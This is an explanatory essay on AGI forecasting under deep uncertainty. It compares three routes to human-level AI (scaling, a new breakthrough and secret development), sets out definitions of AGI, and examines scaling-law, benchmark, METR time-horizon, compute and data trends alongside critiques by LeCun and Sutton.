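# Routes to human-level AI under deep uncertainty: scaling, a new breakthrough or secret development

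## Three routes to human-level AI, and what deep uncertainty means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people do. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes it as a concrete target that many of the largest AI organisations have set for the next decade. Forecasters disagree widely about when it will arrive. Their forecasts, called timelines, are best expressed as probability distributions over years.

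Much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from disagreement about how it will be built. Today's methods may be enough, in which case AGI will arrive once companies train large enough models for long enough. If they are not, AGI will first require a new idea, which may bring a sudden jump in capability. A company or government may also build AGI in secret, in which case the date that outsiders are trying to forecast could already have passed.

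### A picture of each route

Scaling means improving models by adding compute (the calculation that training or running a model takes), data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with only incremental changes of method. In the present recipe, as Genewein and colleagues describe it, a large transformer, a type of neural network, first learns to predict human-made data, mostly text. It is then fine-tuned in several rounds, many of them using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. The finished model can also use extra calculation for "thinking" before it answers. If scaling led to human-level AI, a company might train a larger model every year by roughly the same recipe. One year's model might do a week of an engineer's work unaided and the next year's a month of it, an advance that users of the first would find believable. The models would take over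 more and more of the work on their successors. Eventually one of them would do most office jobs as well as the people who hold them, without its builders being able to identify a single idea that made the difference.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took a position close to this in November 2026. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that Wang thinks models no longer lack intelligence and that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Wang's view is informed, but Meta has bet heavily on this route, so he also has a stake in its success.

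The breakthrough route could begin with a few slow years in which larger models stop getting much better. Then a small group finds a learning procedure that lets a system pick up a new job from a few days' experience, as a person does. The group can immediately run the new method in data centres that companies built for the old models, a stock of computers that forecasters call a hardware overhang. Within weeks the group goes from a toy demonstration to a human-level system, and soon afterwards the system is improving itself.

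Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has made one of the most detailed cases that a new method is necessary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American policy research organisation RAND, summarises his argument that systems that generate text one piece at a time have no model of the world, no grounding in the senses and no capacity for planning. A person can believe that a new method is necessary without expecting a rapid takeoff after it. LeCun does not expect one, and has said that human-level AI will take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer.

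In the secret route, a company might finish training a model in March and find that it can do the jobs of the company's own researchers. The company keeps the model private, perhaps because it is too dangerous or too expensive to serve, or because the lead is worth more than the sales. It uses thousands of copies to develop the next model. Until the news gets out in December, outsiders are still using last year's product and extrapolating from its scores.

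A mild version of this is routine, because every company has internal models that it has trained and may use itself but has not released. According to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a conference audience on 1 December 2026 that his company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of, a claim the audience could not test.

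### Three questions, and the ways the answers combine

The three pictures are different kinds of claims rather than rival answers to one question. Scaling is about method, the breakthrough story is about both method and speed, and secrecy is only about who knows of the work.

| Route | What method? | How sudden? | Who knows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Today's, with refinements | Usually gradual, but fast if AI takes over AI research | Usually the public, through releases |
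| Breakthrough | A new one | Sudden in the usual telling, but it need not be | Anyone or no one |
| Secret development | Either | Either | Insiders |

A laboratory can make a breakthrough in secret, or secretly reach AGI by scaling alone. A takeoff also does not require humans to find a new method first. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, argued in lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that capabilities will probably grow much faster within a year or two because AI is starting to automate AI research.

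The routes can also affect one another. Genewein and colleagues, who write about progress beyond AGI but use the same categories, expect several pathways to run in parallel, and the search for new paradigms to intensify if scaling reaches a limit. Models produced by scaling might find the new method. Some sceptics reject that possibility. In the strongest form of their view, as Sarma and colleagues describe it, current systems can neither reach AGI nor invent the architecture that would, so people have to make the conceptual leap and no amount of automated research brings it closer.

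Scaling and a breakthrough are methods, and either could happen in secret, so a forecaster who gives 60% to scaling, 30% to a breakthrough and 10% to secrecy is wrongly treating the three as separate alternatives. It makes more sense to estimate first how likely each method is, and then, for each method, how likely the builders would be to finish before outsiders knew.

### What counts as AGI

All of this assumes that people would recognise AGI when it came, but by late 2026 they disagreed about whether existing systems qualified. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of the AGI era. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. In Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026),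 a Chinese commentary on the same model, Hu Zhe counted four incompatible definitions, based on economic value, learning efficiency, the profile of cognitive abilities and the acceleration of research, so a model can qualify under one but not another. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick set the bar at the level of most human experts on most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer, and judged that Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" met it.

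When AI counts as human-level depends partly on how AGI is defined. Sarma and colleagues define it as a system that can do "most economically valuable work" at least as well as people, in many different fields. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind define it as one that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. The median human cannot read an X-ray or draft a merger agreement, but an employer paying for that work compares the system with a radiologist or a lawyer. On most specialised work, the median-human standard is therefore lower, and AI would reach it sooner. On some other tasks, the order could be reversed. Almost anyone can learn the habits of a new office over a month and remember them the next, but a system that cannot do this might still do a good deal of paid work in short pieces. Google (2025) also described AGI without the word "median", as AI that is at least as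 capable as humans at most cognitive tasks.

The RAND wording, restricted to cognitive work so that it leaves out plumbing and nursing, is the default sense of AGI from here on.

The effect on dates is visible in a single person's forecasts. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg gave even odds that "minimal AGI", an agent that handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, would arrive by 2028. He put "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including new scientific theories, three to six years later. In late November 2026 Inc. Russia reported that Legg had raised his 50% to 65%, but its account refers only to "AGI", so readers could not tell from it that the figure was for the easier milestone. The gap is far wider among surveyed AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues cite medians of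 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Part of that gap reflects the difference between having a capability and using it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; it is deployed in widely used products; and it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. The secret route falls entirely within the first stage.

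### Refinement or paradigm shift

A refinement improves the current method, while a paradigm shift changes the basic method, for instance by introducing a new architecture or learning procedure. It is hard to draw a line between the two, but what would count as AGI "without major innovation" depends on where it is drawn.

Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that the AI paradigm of 2026 is insufficient for human-level AGI without additions. They say researchers are trying to add much longer working memory, continual learning (the ability to keep learning after training ends) and sound decision-making in interactive settings. They call these additions "evolutions" of the paradigm, partly because a very large community is already working on them with the biggest models. They reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture or a move to analogue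 computing. They mention world models, meaning internal representations of how an environment behaves, under both headings.

RAND's reviewers draw the line between scaling and a paradigm shift differently. They class a researcher who expects scaling to continue but thinks targeted architectural innovations are also necessary as a paradigm shift advocate, at the nearer end of that camp. Google DeepMind's authors would count many of the same innovations as evolutions, so the same researcher can fall into different camps depending on who does the sorting. Sarma and colleagues associate the camps with different dates: the late 2020s to early 2030s for scaling, the mid-2030s to 2040s for the nearer end of the paradigm shift camp, and the 2050s or later for its sceptical end.

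The most important case is reasoning models, which learn to work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Genewein and colleagues count reasoning inside the current paradigm, and there is a good argument for this, since the underlying transformer and its first stage of training are unchanged. But reasoning also gave developers something new to scale. A model can now improve by computing for longer on each answer, to some degree independently of its size, and the later stages of training have begun to use more compute than the first. Some people in the field felt at the time that this was a break with what came before. Wang recalled when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 began to solve the hardest problems of an American mathematics competition in December 2024, and compared it to realising that everything was about to change.

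The gains since 2024 are evidence for scaling if reasoning was a refinement. If it was a shift, they suggest that progress needed a new idea and that the field found one in time, but that the idea didn't lead to an overnight leap to superintelligence. Both readings are reasonable. It would help forecasters betting on "no major innovation" to write down beforehand whether continual learning, for example, would count as one.

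### Jumps, takeoffs and surprises

A sudden advance, or discontinuity, is a jump in some measure of progress. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that it equals. If a score has been rising by 4 points a year and a new system beats the trend by 40, the discontinuity is worth ten years. For a quantity that multiplies each year, the size is the number of yearly multiplications that the jump equals. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, an algorithm that suddenly did the same job with a thousandth of the compute would be worth three years, because 1,000 is 10 × 10 × 10. The size depends on the measure, so the same system can be a large discontinuity in mathematics and none in office work.

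Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. Sarma and colleagues report that the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last: decades or centuries for a slow one, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. In 2018, Christiano used economic growth instead, calling a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even this slow takeoff would require growth of about 19% a year (the fourth root of 2 is 1.19), far beyond historical experience. The two definitions can give different results. If models inside a laboratory went from human level to far beyond it in six months while the company released nothing, the takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's definition, but economic statistics would not yet show one.

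AI progress can surprise the public without any discontinuity. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. At a success rate of 50%, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to figures that Sarma and colleagues cite. If a company exactly on that trend released nothing for 14 months, customers would see a fourfold leap in its next product, although its engineers had seen two ordinary doublings. An observer who sees only releases therefore cannot easily tell a breakthrough from steady progress during a long gap between releases. A real jump can also go largely unnoticed if it appears in a published paper and few people understand what it means.

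### A die with an unknown number of faces

Someone who throws an ordinary die faces risk. The result is unknown, but each face has a known chance of one in six, which repeated throws would confirm. Now suppose the number of faces is unknown. Someone who believes there are six puts the chance of rolling a one at 17%, and someone who believes there are twenty puts it at 5%. Giving each belief equal weight yields ½ × 1/6 + ½ × 1/20, or about 11%. That is roughly the chance for a die with nine faces, although neither person believes the die has nine.

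The third person's 11% came entirely from the equal weights, which nobody had an argument for. A defender of ordinary probability can object that the case is nothing new, because the person could still bet on the 11% and improve it with further throws. A single 14, for example, would rule out the six-faced die. That is correct for the die, but forecasters will not see AGI arrive repeatedly, so they cannot correct their weights this way.

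Deep uncertainty means that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. AGI forecasting meets all three conditions. Some experts model capability as rising with compute, while others model it as depending on a new idea. Forecasters have no resolved AGI forecasts to check their probabilities against. A government official and a venture capitalist may accept the same forecast but weigh its dangers and benefits differently. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so more data of the same kind may not settle the disagreement soon.

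Under these conditions a single date can mislead, as the nine-faced die did. Suppose we give RAND's three ranges some invented weights: 40% that scaling delivers AGI between 2027 and 2032, 20% that it takes targeted innovations and comes between 2035 and 2049, and 40% that it comes in 2050 or later. If the probability is spread evenly inside each range, the median falls in 2042, in the middle of the range with the least probability. Moving 15 points from the last group to the first lowers the median to 2032. A reader who saw only the two dates could not tell that the ten-year difference came from a modest change of mind about method. Genewein and colleagues warn that a median may be of little use to decision-makers for a related reason, which is that when growth is exponential or faster, small errors in the rate soon become enormous errors in the result. RAND's reviewers therefore advise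 planners to prepare for a range of futures.

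## Trend data: how far scaling has gone and how far it can go

Forecasters who give the scaling route a large weight usually extrapolate from two trends. For over a decade, AI companies have trained models with more and more parameters, data and compute, and the models have kept getting better. Researchers connect the two trends with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute.

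### The scaling law

During a language model's first stage of training, its error, L, is high when it gave little probability to the piece of text that actually came next. The best-known formula for this error is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training text, counted in tokens (words or fragments of words). E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra error from a model that is too small, and the third is the extra error from too little text. Their sum is the reducible error. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

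Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and estimated exponents of about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so if a company has ten times as much compute and splits the increase evenly, each of them grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.16. The parameter term shrinks to 3.16^−0.34 = 0.68 of its old value and the data term to 3.16^−0.28 = 0.72, so the reducible error falls by roughly 30%.

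The total error falls much less. Chinchilla, DeepMind's model from that paper, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The fitted constants give it an error of about 1.94, of which 1.69 is irreducible, and ten times the compute would lower the total to about 1.86. Researchers often convert this error into perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would be just as hard to choose between. The tenfold increase would lower Chinchilla's perplexity from about 6.9 to about 6.5. Each further tenfold increase removes about 30% of the remaining reducible error, so halving it takes about a hundred times the compute.

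In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had already shown in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that error fell smoothly as models, datasets and compute grew, with some trends holding across a factor of more than ten million. They advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann's team found that data should instead grow about as fast as parameters. Chinchilla then beat Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size that had used about the same compute. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI refitted the data from the 2022 study and got different exponents, about 0.35 and 0.37, which would raise the saving in the example to about a third.

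The smooth decline has held up after every correction, but the details a company would need to plan a training run have changed twice. Genewein and colleagues describe scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, and note that simple versions sometimes break down. Outsiders may soon be able to check scaling laws on newer models. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that OpenAI has published how its pretraining perplexity improved over time and has asked other companies to do the same.

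Even an exact forecast of next year's error would not tell us what next year's model could do. The error is an average over all kinds of text, and a given skill may affect very little of it. A model could learn long multiplication perfectly and its average error would hardly change, because few documents contain any. Error is an even weaker guide to performance on tasks with many steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a 20-step task in 12% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it in 82%. The scaling law does not show at what error a model improves from 90% to 99%, and researchers disagree about how suddenly abilities emerge, so they have to test the models to find out what scaling has achieved.

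### The Epoch index, and tests that wear out

Few tests are both easy enough to measure an AI system from 2022 and hard enough to measure one from 2026. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by fitting a statistical model that assigns each system an ability and each test a difficulty. Systems that took several tests make it possible to place those tests on the same scale.

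Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics alone, but on software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

The best score has been rising steadily. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives Epoch's estimate as 14 points a year since the end of 2024. OpenAI, using its own internal version of the index, puts the pace at 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Neither figure suggests a plateau or a sudden jump, so the index has so far risen as proponents of the scaling route would expect.

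Individual tests have had short lives. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, lasted about 14 months. The best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems when Epoch launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

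Scores have also risen on the ARC-AGI tests, which require a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles. François Chollet published the first set in 2019, and models needed about five years to master most of it. The third version, a set of interactive games, came out in March 2026, when the best model scored about half a percent. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Only the second score leaves almost no room for improvement, and part of it comes from the software around the model.

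These collapses look more dramatic than the index because of how tests work. If most of a test's problems are similarly difficult, a model slightly below that level solves almost none of them and a model slightly above it solves almost all. Scores then stay flat for a long time and jump suddenly, even if ability rises steadily. Developers also try to do well on famous tests, which is one reason to look at work that nobody designed as a test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch tried six models on its own staff's tasks. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

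### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR's time horizon measures AI models in an intuitive unit, human working time. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person, often by paying people to do it. It then runs a model on all the tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The model's 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

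METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) first reported the doubling time of about seven months. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a faster doubling time of 131 days for models released from 2023 on. The figures below up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The last row is based on a different set of tasks and comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relies on a report in The Information.

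| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. To estimate a model's 50% time horizon, it needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest ones METR had. The estimate for that model was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR had also measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*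 (Cotra, 2026) called this prediction much too conservative, but warned that the test could barely distinguish between models at that level.

METR responded with a harder test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, updated the test with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal reports that the horizon is now doubling every 3.6 months and that the exponential trend has not broken. A working week is about 40 hours, so Cotra's 80th percentile turned out to be nearly right.

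Models did much worse on open-ended tasks, which don't have answers that can be checked and make up much of the work AGI would have to do. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the results and found none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

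The slope of METR's time horizon trend has held up well, but the horizons themselves are less certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people doing the same task would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the human times for the longest tasks are too short, and the doubling time could also change.

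Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that some doublings of the time horizon are easier than others. He used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but climbs steadily at other lengths. A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Part of the rapid progress between GPT-4 and o1 may have come from passing through the range where difficulty hardly rises. That makes the later gains more impressive, since models made them at lengths where difficulty rises faster.

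METR measures horizons at success rates of 50% and 80%, and the choice between them matters too. According to the METR figures listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 50% horizon rose from 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 80% horizon rose only from 49 minutes to 70. The 80% figures matter more to an employer who cannot check every piece of work.

Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a program can score every task in the original set and that none requires dealing with other agents. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam tried to measure the gap between METR's results and real work using data that Google and OpenAI have released about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, he estimates a horizon of about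 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. METR-style extrapolations would give horizons 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He adds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

The gap in level looks real, though METR had expected part of it, because experts working in their own field finish tasks much faster than the generally skilled people it timed. The claim about growth is less secure. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 23% of tasks of that length in March 2026 and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, they went from 13% to 35%. Because the agents did better on these longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, the horizon at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months, provided the researchers gave them similar kinds of work throughout,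 which iXBT notes may not be the case.

### Money, chips, power and text

AI progress so far has depended on exponentially growing inputs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, based on three factors. Each year, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, companies invest 2.5 times as much in hardware, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result to a third. Together these multiply to 11.25, which they round down to ten. If this growth lasted until the end of the decade, effective compute would increase about a thousandfold.

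Money is the easiest factor to calculate. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025. That growth is already below the 2.5-fold pace, although the total includes spending on things other than AI. At 2.5 times a year, spending would reach $11 trillion in 2029, roughly a tenth of the world economy. At 77% a year, it would reach about $4 trillion in 2029 and $7 trillion in 2030. Investors might pay for a few more years of such growth if revenue kept up, but the faster rate can hardly last beyond 2028 unless AI has by then made the world economy much larger.

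Chip supply has roughly kept pace with the spending. Nvidia sold $89 billion of data-centre products in the quarter to July 2026, and its total revenue had doubled in a year, as Fortune reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*. Chip supply is limited mostly by lead time. Factories take years to build, and advanced packaging and fast memory have been in short supply.

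Power is harder to expand quickly, because a large site needs generators, transmission lines and permits. Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. In 2025, Epoch and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, projected that the largest single training run would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. The top of that range is about 3% of average American electricity use. A country could supply that much power, but hardly at one site, so developers would probably have to spread a training run over several.

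In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch compared the physical limits on scaling in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* Power was the tightest one they found. By their central estimates, it would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, while chips would allow 9 × 10²⁹. A run at the power limit would use about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, which would leave room for several more years of growth at the historical rate.

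Training text may run short sooner. *Will we run out of data?*, by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch, estimates that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens and that developers will have used all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. The scaling law gives a similar date. The stock is about 214 times the amount of text used to train Chinchilla. If parameters grew by the same factor, the training run would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 1,300 times the estimated total for GPT-4, which was trained in 2022. Compute for the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate a run of this size would come in 2027 or 2028. Many developers will run out of text earlier, because they train smaller models on more text than the formula recommends to make them cheaper to run.

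The usual reply is synthetic data, text that models write for other models to learn from. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models deteriorate when trained repeatedly on unfiltered output from their predecessors. But synthetic data can help when something outside the model checks it. For example, a company can have a model attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, discard the wrong answers and train the next model on the correct solutions. The check adds information that the first model didn't have. Genewein and colleagues think that data of this kind, along with records of systems acting in simulations and in the real world, may get developers past the shortage relatively smoothly. Checked data is easiest to produce where answers are easy to check, and the METR update suggests that models are already strongest there.

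Human-written text will therefore probably be the first input to limit scaling, around 2028, but it also has the best substitute. Money is the next limit, because on the figures above the growth of investment has to slow between about 2028 and 2030, roughly when power becomes hard to obtain. If spending then stayed flat, cheaper computing and better algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 a year, assuming that algorithms kept improving without ever larger experiments. A hundredfold increase, enough to halve the reducible error, would take three years instead of two.

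### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Since 2024 much of the improvement has come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and from letting models think longer before each answer. The formula for L covers neither use of compute. The early gains were large. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, report that the leading score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25% within 2025. They stress that gains like this came largely without larger training runs. A forecaster who tracked only the size of training runs would therefore have missed these gains.

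Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in a series of essays from 2025 that improving models through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning takes more computation for each gain than pretraining does. A model gets a correction at every token when it learns to predict text, but when it learns from working through a long problem, it may write tens of thousands of tokens and find out only whether the final answer was right. Ord also compared slopes on the charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning models. Raising a score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times more computation per answer, or roughly 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. By his estimate, matching the improvement from 100 times more pretraining would take about 1,000 times more computation per answer, or a million times more reinforcement learning.

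According to Ord, reinforcement learning looked cheap because companies started out doing almost none of it. If it accounts for 1% of the training bill, a company can do ten times as much and pay only 9% more. Once it accounts for half, the next tenfold increase multiplies the whole bill by 5.5. Longer thinking has a different drawback, since a company pays for it every time someone asks a question but pays for training only once. In a 2026 discussion of the series on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027 on.

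METR found something similar when it gave AI agents a budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human volunteers spend the equivalent of about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents were better value than people only up to a total budget of $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. They found cheap improvements quickly, then gained less and less from further spending.

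Epoch replies to Ord that high costs fall quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score on reasoning, mathematics and science tests has fallen about 13-fold a year, and a more cautious study that found a 5- to 10-fold annual fall. At 13-fold a year, an answer that needs 1,000 times more thinking would cost no more than an answer does today in under three years. At Genewein and colleagues' conservative fourfold rate for underlying computing costs, it would take five years. OpenAI's latest release fits the faster rate. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports the company's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, beat its September predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

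Ord and Epoch largely measure different things. Epoch tracks the falling price of results that models can already achieve, while Ord asks what the next gain will cost. A company can therefore spend more at the frontier even as last year's abilities become almost free. OpenAI seems to be in that position. TechRadar reports that the median researcher there used about $2,400 of AI agents a day in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September. Ord's question matters more for forecasts of AGI. Falling prices still help, because they let a company buy more attempts and more practice for the same money, but they would have to keep falling faster than the requirements rise. Neither the Epoch index nor the time horizon showed the slowdown by late 2026. Ord expects it in 2027, so his argument can be tested in the next year or two.

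### What an extrapolation can establish

In 2025, METR extrapolated the trend of the previous six years and projected that, if it lasted two to four more, AI agents would handle a wide range of week-long tasks. Models reached week-long tasks on METR's software tests after about a year and a half, if anything sooner than projected. But results on open-ended work show that they do not yet handle a wide range of tasks of that length.

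The same extrapolation today starts from 40 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 50 times longer, or 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach that length 20 months after the release of GPT-6 Astra, in the spring of 2028. At the old rate of seven months, it would do so around the start of 2030. If real tasks are 33 times harder than METR's, as Naam's figure for OpenAI implies, AI would reach year-long real tasks another five doublings later, which is a year and a half at the faster rate. All these dates fall at or before the point where money and power become scarce, which makes the scaling route credible in the short run. A slower doubling time could push the dates past that point.

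The calculation supports a forecast of continued progress on the kind of work that METR measures, but not a forecast of AGI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made this objection to the original study, which many readers had taken as confirmation that AGI was five years away. An AI system with a horizon of a year on checkable software tasks might be able to run a department, or it might still be unable to tell which of two research ideas is worth pursuing. Fixing that weakness could require an idea from outside the present method. The data fit both possibilities, because the trend comes from tasks with clear answers. METR added tasks that depend on judgment only in November 2026, so nobody has a trend for them yet.

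## Arguments from theory: whether a new idea is needed and whether it would bring a jump

Trend data cannot show whether more scaling will fix AI models' weakness at tasks that call for judgment. Several prominent researchers argue that it will not, because of how the models learn, and that AGI therefore needs a new idea. Some researchers expect such an idea to turn weak systems into superhuman ones within months, while others expect a clumsy first version followed by years of improvement.

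### What the critics think is missing

Yann LeCun thinks language models lack a proper world model. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he outlined a system that would use one to plan. Before clearing a table, for example, it would predict where several ways of doing it would leave the glasses, and choose the safest. A language model only predicts the next piece of text, and LeCun thinks its mistakes accumulate as it writes, so a long enough text is almost certain to go wrong.

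Experiments suggest that text prediction can produce a world model, though sometimes a poor one. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello without showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the network chose moves that suited the altered position. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi directions in New York. The models gave nearly perfect routes, but their internal map was full of impossible streets, and closing 1% of the real streets cut their accuracy to about 67%.

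LeCun also argues that text carries too little information. In 2024 he calculated that a large language model trains on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, while a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, 50 times as much. But children born blind miss nearly all of that data and still learn to talk and reason. If visual data were all that models lacked, developers could add video to the present recipe, which would still be scaling. LeCun has underestimated text before. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly by early 2023.

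Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks language models cannot learn from experience once training ends. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen when it acts. In his view, the model has no goal in the world, so it cannot tell from the results whether it did the right thing. Supporters of scaling often cite Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues that general methods that use growing compute beat methods that build in human knowledge. Sutton thinks the lesson may count against language models, because they depend on human text and may be outperformed by systems that learn from their own experience.

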